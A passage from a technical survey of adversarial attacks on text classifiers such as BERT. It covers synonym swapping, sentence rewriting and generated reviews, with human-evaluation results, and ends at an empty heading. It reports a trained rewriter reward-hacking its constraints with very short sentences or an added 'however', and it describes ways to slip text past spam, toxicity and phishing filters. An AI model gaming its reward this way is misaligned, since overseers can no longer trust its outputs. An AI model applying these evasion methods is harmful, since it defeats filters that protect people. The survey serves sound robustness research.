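In a headline about a private team launching a rocket, the embeddings produced "soldier" and "undercover" as replacements for "private", and BERT, with the word hidden, produced candidates that included "google" and "baltimore". The last column probably makes the candidates look worse than they are, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge these words.

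An attack's constraints are supposed to remove unsuitable candidates. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A higher similarity threshold therefore favours changes of tense or number, which usually break the grammar.

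Sentence encoders are no better at catching bad replacements. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, its similarity to the source mostly stayed above 0.80. Many attacks set their similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave almost the same scores as replacing them with synonyms, probably because few encoders are trained to tell apart sentences that share most of their words. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) had already used this weakness to attack the encoders themselves, by searching for antonym swaps that kept the similarity score high.

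Larger encoders had the same problem in Chiang and Lee's tests. Two models trained on human ratings of sentence similarity did better with antonyms, but the one based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, still couldn't reliably separate synonyms that match a word's sense in the sentence from those that match a different sense.

Grammar checkers miss many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to ungrammatical forms. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It flagged no error in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" as a complete sentence or in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

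This casts doubt on TFAdjusted's apparently perfect grammar. Its high word threshold makes it more likely to replace a word with another form of the same word, and its grammar check often accepts the result. In AG News items, TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Readers may well agree that such changes preserve the meaning, which would help to explain TFAdjusted's high ratings.

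### Larger human studies

Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual replacements from TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, ten workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside an 11-word excerpt, on a scale from 1 to 7. Although workers were asked directly about meaning, many in a trial run agreed that "bad" could replace "good", so the researchers added a note that fitting the sentence was not enough.

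When workers saw the words in context, they rated TextFooler's replacements 3.47 on average and BAE's 1.85, although BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks. Workers at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, compared with 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

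Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 6%, and with four it is 0.3%. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and 1% of BAE's were valid. This is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

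The formula assumes that acceptable replacements are spread evenly over the texts. If they cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than it predicts. In the extreme case, 24% of TextFooler's texts would contain only acceptable replacements and the rest would contain none, so 24% of the attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. They did not have people rate complete texts to test this.

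A text can fail a human check of meaning and still keep its correct label. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", reversing the phrase's meaning. Readers still gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

That review comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), in which 43 crowdworkers tried to fool RoBERTa by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the model's prediction after each change, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. They succeeded on 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve both.

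A separate group of 120 people then rated the sentiment of the resulting texts. Only 58% of the crowdworkers' successful texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. One possible reason is that people who can watch the prediction have an incentive to choose whichever word changes it most, as a greedy search does. Another 120 people rated how natural the texts were. Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, the ratings did not differ significantly between the crowdworkers' texts and those of any automatic attack. The crowdworkers needed about 11 queries per success, not counting those used to colour the words, while TextFooler needed 515 and SememePSO about 141,000.

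The largest study is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts had at most 50 words. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts.

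Both studies tested the attacks in the following table. The IMDB column comes from Mozes and colleagues and the other three from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Label kept, IMDB | Label kept, short texts | Suspected by readers | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (faster version) | 86% | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| SememePSO | 82% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
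| BAE | 82% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

On short texts, readers labelled TextFooler's output almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. On BAE's output they did little better than chance, although annotators in BAE's own evaluation had given the expected label about 84% of the time. All four attacks, especially BAE and SememePSO, kept the label more often on the longer IMDB reviews, possibly because these contain more clues to the writer's opinion.

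Dyrmishi and colleagues included similar numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, so their sample probably contains a higher proportion of heavily edited texts than the attacks normally produce. Heavier editing made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on how often they chose the correct label.

Readers reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Oddly, readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they noticed errors but 73.0% of those that seemed correct, perhaps because people expect human writers to make mistakes. Clarity mattered much more, as readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest.

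### How much the corrections say about the models

The evidence supports the claim that published success rates greatly overstate how often BERT fails when every replacement preserves the meaning. This is narrower than Hauser and colleagues' conclusion that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest. Valid attacks could succeed more often than TFAdjusted does, because strict thresholds also remove good replacements. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted some replacements that scored well below the thresholds Morris and colleagues had chosen.

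There is also strong evidence that the models make real mistakes on sentiment, even though the altered wording may be strange. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of the reviews, but readers gave 93% of the resulting texts their original sentiment. The same may not hold for SNLI and MNLI, where changing one noun can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues asked people to rate altered texts from SNLI, but Morris, Hauser, Mozes, Dyrmishi and their colleagues did not do so for either dataset.

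Some convincing examples pass even the strict filters. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", which changed BERT's prediction. The attack produced 825 adversarial texts from the 9,595 MR training sentences. A success rate of about 10% can be enough for an attacker with many texts to choose from. If each of 20 spam messages had an independent 10.6% chance of yielding a version that fools the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 89%.

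Not every attacker needs to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF to readers who know it has been altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, point to fake news and phishing, where the text must get past a filter and then convince a person. They say that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, and that they don't mean to call any existing attack worse than claimed.

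The evidence is more damaging to synonym swapping as a way to find a model's errors. Few candidate replacements are real synonyms, and the automatic checks miss many of the bad ones. Someone therefore has to read the text from each successful attack to find out whether the model was wrong or the attack had changed the correct answer. Hauser and colleagues argue that a 10–20% success rate with valid examples would be more useful than an 80–90% rate with nonsense.

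Better word choice may not be enough, given how hard the crowdworkers found the task. Many sentences may have no single-word replacements that fool the model and preserve the meaning. Mozes and colleagues suggest allowing changes to whole phrases, which would give an attacker more ways to say the same thing. A model that resists careful synonym swaps may still be fooled by such changes, and Morris and colleagues left open how robust BERT would be to paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

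## Rewriting the whole sentence with conditional BERT sampling

Researchers were attacking language models with whole sentences before most of the synonym attacks existed. Two sentence-level methods appeared in 2017 and two more in 2018, the year of the genetic attack and a year before TextFooler. The human studies of synonym swapping came later, so they can't have prompted these methods. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020) wrote in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* that they had found little work on sentence-level changes, but they cited none of the four earlier papers.

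### Sentence-level attacks in 2017 and 2018

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) left the source text intact and added a sentence to it. The target models answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by copying words from the paragraph. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the paper's AddSent attack replaces names with similar names and other words with antonyms, and picks a fake answer of a suitable type. It then combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that could answer the original question.

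Across 16 systems, the added sentences lowered the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4% to 36.4%. Strings of unconnected words lowered it to 6.7% on the four systems tested. Human scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, mainly because AddSent picks the worst result from up to five versions, which gives people several chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2%. Jia and Liang also considered paraphrasing the text instead, but judged that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

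Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, tried to make small changes in a space of numbers instead of words. They trained a generator, G, to turn a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter, I, to turn a sentence into such a list. The attack on a classifier f looks for the nearest list that changes the prediction:

x′ = G(z), where z minimises |z − I(x)| subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

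The attack samples points around I(x) in a widening range until one of them produces a misclassified sentence. It needs only the classifier's predicted label, but two nearby points can produce sentences with different meanings. For a premise about a man grilling, the attack on the strongest of three SNLI classifiers changed "The man is walking his dog" to "A man is winning a race". In a pilot study of 20 pairs, readers judged 78% of the sentences generated against this classifier to be grammatical, but only 58% to be similar to the originals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed small moves from I(x) would preserve the correct label.

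Paraphrasing offers more control over meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network on over 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence was machine-translated from the Czech version of the other. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, so the network learned to paraphrase a text into a requested structure. For example, it paraphrased "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changed an LSTM's classification from negative to positive.

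The attack tries ten structures per text and succeeds if any paraphrase changes a correct prediction. It succeeded on 41.8% of film review sentences and 33.8% of pairs from SICK, an entailment dataset of short sentences. Translating the text into Czech and back, without choosing a structure, succeeded on about 20% of each. Crowdworkers gave 77% to 78% of the successful paraphrases their original label, which suggests that about a third of the film review sentences had a valid adversarial paraphrase. Most problems arose when a structure didn't suit the sentence. For example, one paraphrase dropped the first two adjectives from a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style".

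In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) also paraphrased sentences by translating them through Portuguese and French, then looked for patterns in the paraphrases that fooled a model. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of a sentiment model's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. Paraphrasing a whole sentence can therefore produce the same edits as word substitution.

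Ribeiro and colleagues counted a paraphrase as equivalent only if the median of at least ten human ratings was 4 or more out of 5. Their automatic method met this standard and fooled the sentiment model in 26% of comparisons, or 33% when people chose among its five best suggestions. The rules also needed checking by experts, who accepted an average of 17 out of 20 for sentiment but fewer than nine out of 20 for questions about images.

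### Three definitions of a permitted change

Xu and colleagues wanted an attack that could reorganise a sentence, as in this example, which BERT classified as world news before the change and as business news after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Turkey | is | put | on track for | EU | membership |
| Rewrite | EU | puts | Turkey | on track for | full | membership |

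The two headlines report nearly the same event. But to allow this rewrite, a rule that checks synonyms position by position would have to accept "EU" for "Turkey" and "Turkey" for "put", and a rule that loose would accept almost anything. Certificates for synonym sets don't cover the rewrite either.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways to define which texts u an attacker may use in place of a source x. The definition behind word substitution allows at most k changes, each to a similar word:

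Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ≠ uᵢ] ≤ k, and cos(E(xᵢ), E(uᵢ)) ≥ ε for every i,

where the sum counts the positions that differ and E(w) is the vector of word w. The Turkey headline satisfies the first condition with k = 4 but fails the second.

A sentence encoder H gives a looser definition, which doesn't depend on matching positions:

cos(H(x), H(u)) ≥ ε.

Xu and colleagues objected that a neural network makes the set of permitted texts hard to analyse. They proposed two separate limits instead:

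ppl(u) ≤ λ × ppl(x), and cos(R(u), R(x)) ≥ ε.

Here ppl is the perplexity under GPT-2, and R is the sum of the GloVe vectors of all the words in a text except stop words. If the source has a perplexity of 40 and λ is 2, the rewrite's perplexity can be at most 80. The objection to neural networks also applies to this definition, since it uses GPT-2, which is a neural network.

Adding up the vectors discards word order, so the definition can accept a change from passive to active. It also gives "France beat Germany" and "Germany beat France" the same sum, and therefore a cosine of 1, and both are equally good English. If the stop words include "not", as TextFooler's list does, adding or removing it doesn't change the sum either.

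The longer a text is, the less each unrelated word lowers its cosine similarity to the original. Suppose a text has 20 content words whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Replacing one word with an unrelated one gives a cosine of 19/20 = 0.95, and replacing two gives 0.90. Words on the same topic have similar vectors, so a real text can have more words replaced before the cosine falls this far. Xu and colleagues also did not use counter-fitted vectors, so many antonyms count as similar.

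### Sampling a new sentence

The attack, called RewritingSampler, uses BERT as a masked language model. It starts with the source text and repeats four steps:

1. It hides the word piece at a random position.
2. BERT gives every word piece z in its vocabulary a probability, p(z), of filling the gap.
3. The attack puts each z into the gap and computes s(z), the cosine similarity between the summed vectors of the resulting text and those of the source. It then gives z a second weight, exp(−κ × max(0, σ − s(z))).
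4. It multiplies p(z) by this weight and draws a word piece at random in proportion to the product. The result goes into the text, even if it is less fluent than the piece it replaces.

The second weight is 1 for any candidate that keeps the similarity above σ. Below σ it falls very quickly, because Xu and colleagues set κ to 1,000. Suppose σ is 0.98, and BERT gives one candidate a probability of 0.30 and another 0.02. If the first lowers the similarity to 0.975, its weight is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and its probability times that weight is 0.002. If the second keeps the similarity at 0.985, its weight is 1 and its product stays at 0.02, so the attack is ten times as likely to choose the second candidate.

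The sampler measures similarity to the source at every step, so the text can't drift away through a series of small changes, as it can in TextFooler. But changes that barely affect the summed vectors, such as a new number or a different word order, can still accumulate.

Two further rules help the attack move words around. It can't delete the last mention of a named entity, such as "Turkey", but it can add the name elsewhere and later delete the first mention. It can also hide three or five neighbouring word pieces at once. When only one is hidden, BERT tends to restore the original word, because the words around it still fit only that one.

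The target model has no influence on any of these steps. The attack only tests whether the finished rewrites fool it, with up to 100 rewrites for each AG News item. BERT's fine-tuning pushes the text towards another class. For each class, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model on the texts of all the other classes. The model that rewrites world news was therefore fine-tuned on sport, business and technology news, and the model that rewrites negative film reviews was fine-tuned only on positive ones.

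### Comparison with TextFooler

Xu and colleagues ran both attacks against BERT and then discarded every text that broke their two limits. The strict filter uses λ = 2 and ε = 0.95, and the loose filter uses λ = 5 and ε = 0.90. For SNLI and MNLI, where the attacks changed only the second sentence, Xu and colleagues lowered ε to 0.90 and 0.80. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the attacks. The AG News results are for the version that hides one word piece at a time.

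| Dataset | TextFooler, strict | RewritingSampler, strict | TextFooler, loose | RewritingSampler, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| MR | 60.1% | 60.7% | 38.7% | 26.9% |
| Yelp | 49.1% | 23.5% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| IMDB | 26.7% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| SNLI | 78.4% | 48.4% | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| MNLI (matched) | 64.6% | 37.0% | 36.9% | 24.2% |

RewritingSampler did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is MR under the strict filter, where TextFooler was ahead by only 0.6 points, but the paper's abstract reports a better success rate on all six datasets. Hiding five word pieces at a time lowered the accuracy on AG News to 49.3% under the loose filter. Under the strict filter it made the attack weaker, with accuracy at 81.5%, probably because larger rewrites seldom stay close enough to the source to pass.

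Both attacks were put through the same filter, but it favours RewritingSampler. The filter measures similarity with summed GloVe vectors, almost the same measure that RewritingSampler is designed to keep high, and fluency with a language model, which RewritingSampler also uses to choose words. TextFooler uses other similarity measures and ignores perplexity. It also stops at the first word replacement that changes the label, so the attack fails if the filter rejects that text, while RewritingSampler can produce many rewrites of the same source. A fairer test would have built the similarity and perplexity limits into TextFooler's search, so that it could continue until it found a text that met them.

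### Changed facts and changed labels

Xu and colleagues did not ask readers to judge the rewrites, and many of the examples they print change the source's meaning. In a story about Colgate-Palmolive, 4,400 job cuts became 1,500. In another, Czech phone companies fined a total of $1.7 million for breaking competition rules instead paid an average of $3.2 billion for breaking banking rules. An American football team that had won 34–31 now had a "21 - to - 22 victory".

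A news item can contain false figures and still belong to the same topic, so some of these texts are valid adversarial examples even though they are bad paraphrases. The football story is still about sport, and BERT misclassified it as world news. The Colgate story is less clear because the rewrite also changed "Toothpaste maker" to "software maker". BERT's label changed from business to technology, which is reasonable for job cuts at a software company.

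Sentiment is more fragile. One negative review complained that a film's ideas "just won't fly with most intelligent viewers". The rewrite began "this rather intelligent movie", and BERT classified it as positive. A language model trained only on positive reviews is likely to produce such changes, and the similarity check can't reliably stop them.

Under the strict filter, the two attacks differed most on SNLI and MNLI, but Xu and colleagues printed no rewritten pairs from either dataset. The results show how often BERT changed its prediction, but not how often it was wrong to do so.

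Their later work addressed several of these problems. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, describe the 2020 paper as an earlier version of the same project. They replaced GloVe with counter-fitted vectors and trained a single language model on texts from every class. Each proposed rewrite u of a source x now receives a score with three parts:

5 × min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 × min(cos(H(u), H(x)) − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(m, 0),

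where H is the Universal Sentence Encoder and m is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. Each part is a penalty that disappears once the text is fluent enough, similar enough or misclassified. For example, a perplexity 10% above the source's costs 0.5, a similarity of 0.93 costs 0.4, and a 73% probability for the correct one of two classes costs 2, for a total of −2.9. If the next proposal scores −3.4, the attack accepts it with probability e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. If it scores higher than −2.9, the attack always accepts it.

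R&R also restores original words at regular intervals, wherever this leaves the target model's label wrong. This makes its output much less like a complete rewrite, and the 2021 paper groups R&R with word-level attacks such as BERT-Attack and CLARE. With a minimum sentence-encoder similarity of 0.95, R&R succeeded against BERT on 54.1% of AG News items and 63.4% of MR sentences, compared with 16.8% and 26.0% for TextFooler.

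This time the evaluation included a human study, with 100 texts per attack and two workers per task. Scores from 0 to 1 measured whether a text still belonged to its original class. On AG News, R&R averaged 0.99 and TextFooler 0.90. On MR, R&R averaged 0.85 and TextFooler 0.92. Preserving sentiment remained harder than preserving topic, even after the attack had stopped training on the opposite class.

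### Rewriters trained for the attack

Before researchers could prompt a large language model to rewrite a text, some trained smaller models to do it. One such attack, DILMA, appeared a few months before RewritingSampler. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) introduced it as a method for sequences of any kind, and Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) applied it to text in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*.

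DILMA retrains a masked language model separately for every source text. The model proposes a text x′, and gradient descent adjusts the model to reduce

β(1 − D(x, x′))² − log(1 − C(x′)).

C(x′) is the probability of the correct class according to a substitute LSTM. D is a neural network's estimate of how many words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn x into x′. The first term is zero when one word differs, 4β when three differ and 16β when five differ. It therefore penalizes rewriting much of a sentence, although DILMA's developers call it a sentence-level attack.

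Neither term measures meaning, so replacing "dull" with "witty" carries no greater penalty than replacing it with "boring". DILMA turned the negative review "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy". It lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa on SST-2 from 94% to 53%, while PWWS lowered it only to 78%. Crowdworkers gave about 70% of the sentences their original label, with hardly any difference between the five attacks they judged. HotFlip scored slightly higher than DILMA (72% against 70%), so these results don't support the abstract's claim that DILMA outperformed its competitors on human evaluation.

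Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained one rewriter for a whole dataset, so that it could attack a new text in milliseconds. They started with T5, a language model that reads one text and writes another, in a version that already produced paraphrases. It then learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. The details are in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), by the same researchers. For a source x with correct label y, a paraphrase x′ earns

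r = max(0, min(α, η × δ × [F_y(x) − F_y(x′)])).

The bracket is the drop in the target model's probability for the correct label, η scales it and α caps it. The constraints enter through δ, which is 1 if the paraphrase satisfies all five of them and 0 if it fails any:

- Another model, trained on entailment, gives less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the source.
- The two texts have a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8.
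- A grammar classifier gives at least a 50% probability that the paraphrase is acceptable English.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase doesn't add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end.

Suppose a paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.40. With η = 1 and a cap above 0.50, its reward is 0.50 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails one, for example because its similarity is only 0.79. Training then subtracts the average reward for paraphrases of that source, say 0.20. This leaves 0.30 for the valid paraphrase, which makes the rewriter more likely to produce it again, and −0.20 for the invalid one, which makes it less likely. To keep the text coherent, training also penalizes the rewriter if its word probabilities move too far from those of the original paraphraser.

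Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints because the rewriter had learned to get rewards by writing very short sentences or by adding a "however" to an otherwise ordinary paraphrase. This is known as reward hacking, and each new constraint blocks only the tricks that the researchers have noticed.

In the 2022 tests on two sentiment datasets, the trained rewriter had about the same success rate as the word-by-word attack that used the most computation, and a much higher one than attacks limited to the same amount of computation as the rewriter. It had 48 attempts per source text and needed only one to succeed. Some of its successful rewrites lost information despite the five checks. For example, a fall in sales "from EUR 59.9 million" in a financial report became a fall "from EUR 59."

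## Generating adversarial reviews without a source text

A trained rewriter doesn't have to search for each attack, but it still needs a text to rewrite. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020; not the Ren of PWWS) removed that requirement in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. They trained a network that writes film reviews from a list of random numbers and a chosen class, positive or negative.

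### The argument from limited source texts

An attack that edits texts can produce adversarial negative reviews only if the attacker already has negative reviews to edit. Ren and colleagues' main objection to such attacks is that labelled texts are always scarce, so the altered versions are few and too much alike. Their example is an attacker who wants to flood a system that monitors public opinion. They add that substituted words can make a text hard to read or change its meaning.

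Generating reviews without a source text has a clearer advantage in variety than in number. A typical IMDB review has 10³¹ variants under the synonym rules of Jia and colleagues, and labels are easy to get because film reviews often come with star ratings. But all those variants make the same points about the same film in the same order, so a website could recognise them as near copies. The generator also needs labelled data, and was trained on 80% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences or on 20,000 IMDB reviews. Once trained, it can produce any number of texts without more labelled data.

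Researchers had already taken this step with images. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x for which

o(x) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label people would give. The definition involves no source image. They used an image generator that takes a class as input, and searched for random inputs that led to misclassified images. Five crowdworkers then labelled each image, and the majority decided.

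One of their targets was a digit classifier with a certificate that small pixel changes could alter at most 5.8% of its correct answers. Workers recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images that this classifier got wrong. The certificate still held, because it covered only small changes to existing images and these images were new. Ren and colleagues also call their method "unrestricted", although they don't cite this paper.

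### From random numbers to a review

Without a source text, there is no label to carry over, so the attacker chooses one first. If the choice is "negative", the generator has to write a review that readers find negative but the target model classifies as positive. The generator's training combines three components.

The first is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to write reviews by copying real ones. An encoder, here a recurrent network, reads a review x and produces two lists of numbers, μ and σ. The program draws a list of random numbers, ε, from a standard normal distribution and computes

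z = μ + σ ∘ ε,

where ∘ multiplies the lists number by number. A second recurrent network, the decoder, receives z and a vector for the class, and tries to write x again word by word. The loss is

L_VAE = −E[log p(x | z)] + α KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The first term is high when the decoder copies the review badly. The second measures how far the distribution of z for this review, q(z | x), is from a standard normal distribution. For each number in z it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 6.3 if μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, but only 0.03 if μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.9. This penalty keeps the z values of real reviews close to the standard normal distribution, so the decoder can later turn a random draw from that distribution into a new review without a source text. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 during training, because otherwise the decoder tends to ignore z.

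The second component rewards errors by the target model. If y_t is the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to predict, the adversarial loss is

L_adv = −log P(y_t).

The loss is 2.3 when the target model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.10, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.90. Training needs white-box access because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the target model. As in GBDA, the target model receives weighted mixtures of word vectors during training.

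The third component is a discriminator for each class. D_k is a small network that estimates the probability that a review of class k is real and not generated. It learns to increase

log D_k(x) + log(1 − D_k(x′)),

where x is a real review and x′ a generated one, while the generator learns to decrease it. The full objective for the generator is

L_VAE + φ L_adv + Σₖ [log D_k(x) + log(1 − D_k(x′))],

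where φ sets how much fooling the target matters.

Suppose the chosen class is "negative" and φ is 7. The table compares three invented texts, using invented probabilities. It leaves out L_VAE and the term for real reviews, which does not depend on the generator.

| Generated text | Target: "positive" | Discriminator: "real" | φ L_adv alone | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dull, lifeless film" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
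| "A wonderful film" | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "I was thrilled when this awful film ended" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.19 |

Without a discriminator, "A wonderful film" has the lowest loss. The target classifies it as positive, as the attacker wanted, but so would any reader. Real negative reviews seldom look like this, so a discriminator easily identifies it as generated. Adding one therefore makes the third text the best choice.

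Ren and colleagues first train the autoencoder and the target model separately. They then freeze the target and update the discriminators and the generator in turn, which takes about one hour for Rotten Tomatoes and three for IMDB. After that, the attacker chooses a class, draws a random z and runs the decoder, without querying the target model.

### Results against a small convolutional network

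Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, not BERT. Kim (2014) introduced this kind of network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. It passes 300 filters over windows of three to five words and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the text it occurs. Kim reported accuracies of 76.1% to 81.5% on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, depending on the word vectors. The version that Ren and colleagues attacked was an easy target because it classified only 70.6% of those sentences correctly, compared with 86.0% for BERT. Its accuracy on IMDB was 81.7%.

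In the table, success is the share of 50,000 generated texts that the target classifier did not put in the chosen class. Validity is the share of texts that a manual check placed in the chosen class, out of 100 per setting.

| Setting | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Rotten Tomatoes: validity | IMDB: success | IMDB: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 10.3% | 31% | 20.1% | 21% |
| φ = 1 | 24.5% | 74% | 30.7% | 73% |
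| φ = 3 | 69.4% | 76% | 74.5% | 75% |
| φ = 7 | 90.2% | 75% | 93.9% | 73% |
| φ = 7, no discriminators | 94.1% | 15% | 94.3% | 12% |

Removing the discriminators raises the success rate only slightly, and most of the "successes" are no longer errors by the target classifier. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a supposedly positive review classified as negative is to add words such as "bad".

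The texts written without discriminators are also far less fluent. For Rotten Tomatoes, the paper reports a "perplexity" of 2.79 with discriminators and 7.32 without them, but it omits the exponential from the usual formula. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 16 and 1,500. A few wrong-class words would not raise perplexity that much, so some of the texts written without discriminators probably failed the manual check because they made little sense.

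The autoencoder alone also had low validity, and Ren and colleagues describe its output as mostly neutral. Specifying a class is evidently not enough to make the decoder generate text of that class. This may be because z already encodes the review's sentiment during training, so the class vector adds little information.

The manual check provides only weak support for the validity figures. With 100 texts, a result of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the small differences between values of φ could be due to chance, though the drop to 15% is far too large for that. The paper doesn't report how many people judged each text or how they would have labelled real reviews.

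It is also unclear whether the 100 texts came from all the generated texts or only from those that fooled the target. For Rotten Tomatoes at φ = 7, an estimated 68% of generated texts (0.902 × 0.75) both fooled the model and kept the chosen label if the sample came only from successes. If it came from all texts, the estimate is between 65% and 75%.

One excellent printed example is the positive review "theres no reason to be disappointed", which the target classified as negative with a probability of 0.99. The examples with φ = 7 are much stranger. A negative review has Sandra Bullock "fish out into a dark and poorly executed story" and fail to be "a joyful teacher". A positive one about a virus that crashes in the Himalayas repeats "in a limb" five times. Readers can work out the intended opinion, but they are unlikely to mistake these for human reviews. Ren and colleagues complain that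 people easily detect substituted texts, but they did not test whether people can detect their generated ones.

### Steering a larger language model

The conflict between fooling a classifier and keeping the chosen label also appears with a much more capable writer. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to write toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The prompt set the class by listing example sentences of that kind. To fool HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language, their ALICE method scored each possible next word w by

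½ log p(w | text so far) + ½ log P(wrong class | text so far and w),

where the first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT.

In a test with 125 prompts, this steering raised the share of statements that fooled HateBERT from 16.8% to 26.4%. But annotators found that only 40.3% of the statements written from toxic prompts were toxic, compared with 67.7% without steering. For harmless prompts, the share with the intended label barely changed (92.1% with steering, 95.2% without). Steering towards text that HateBERT would label harmless often made the text itself less toxic, and Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that the method can also be used to detoxify text.

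Newer models still don't reliably write text that matches a requested label. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) used OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model to write 10,000 course reviews, each with one to three requested opinions on aspects such as workload. According to another language model, the average review supported only 58% of its requested opinions. This is harder than writing a positive or negative review, because there are 20 aspects and the instructions encouraged passing mentions. Aperstein and Apartsin filter out reviews that don't support their labels. An attacker could do the same, since a generator can easily replace the discarded texts.

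### Speed and variety

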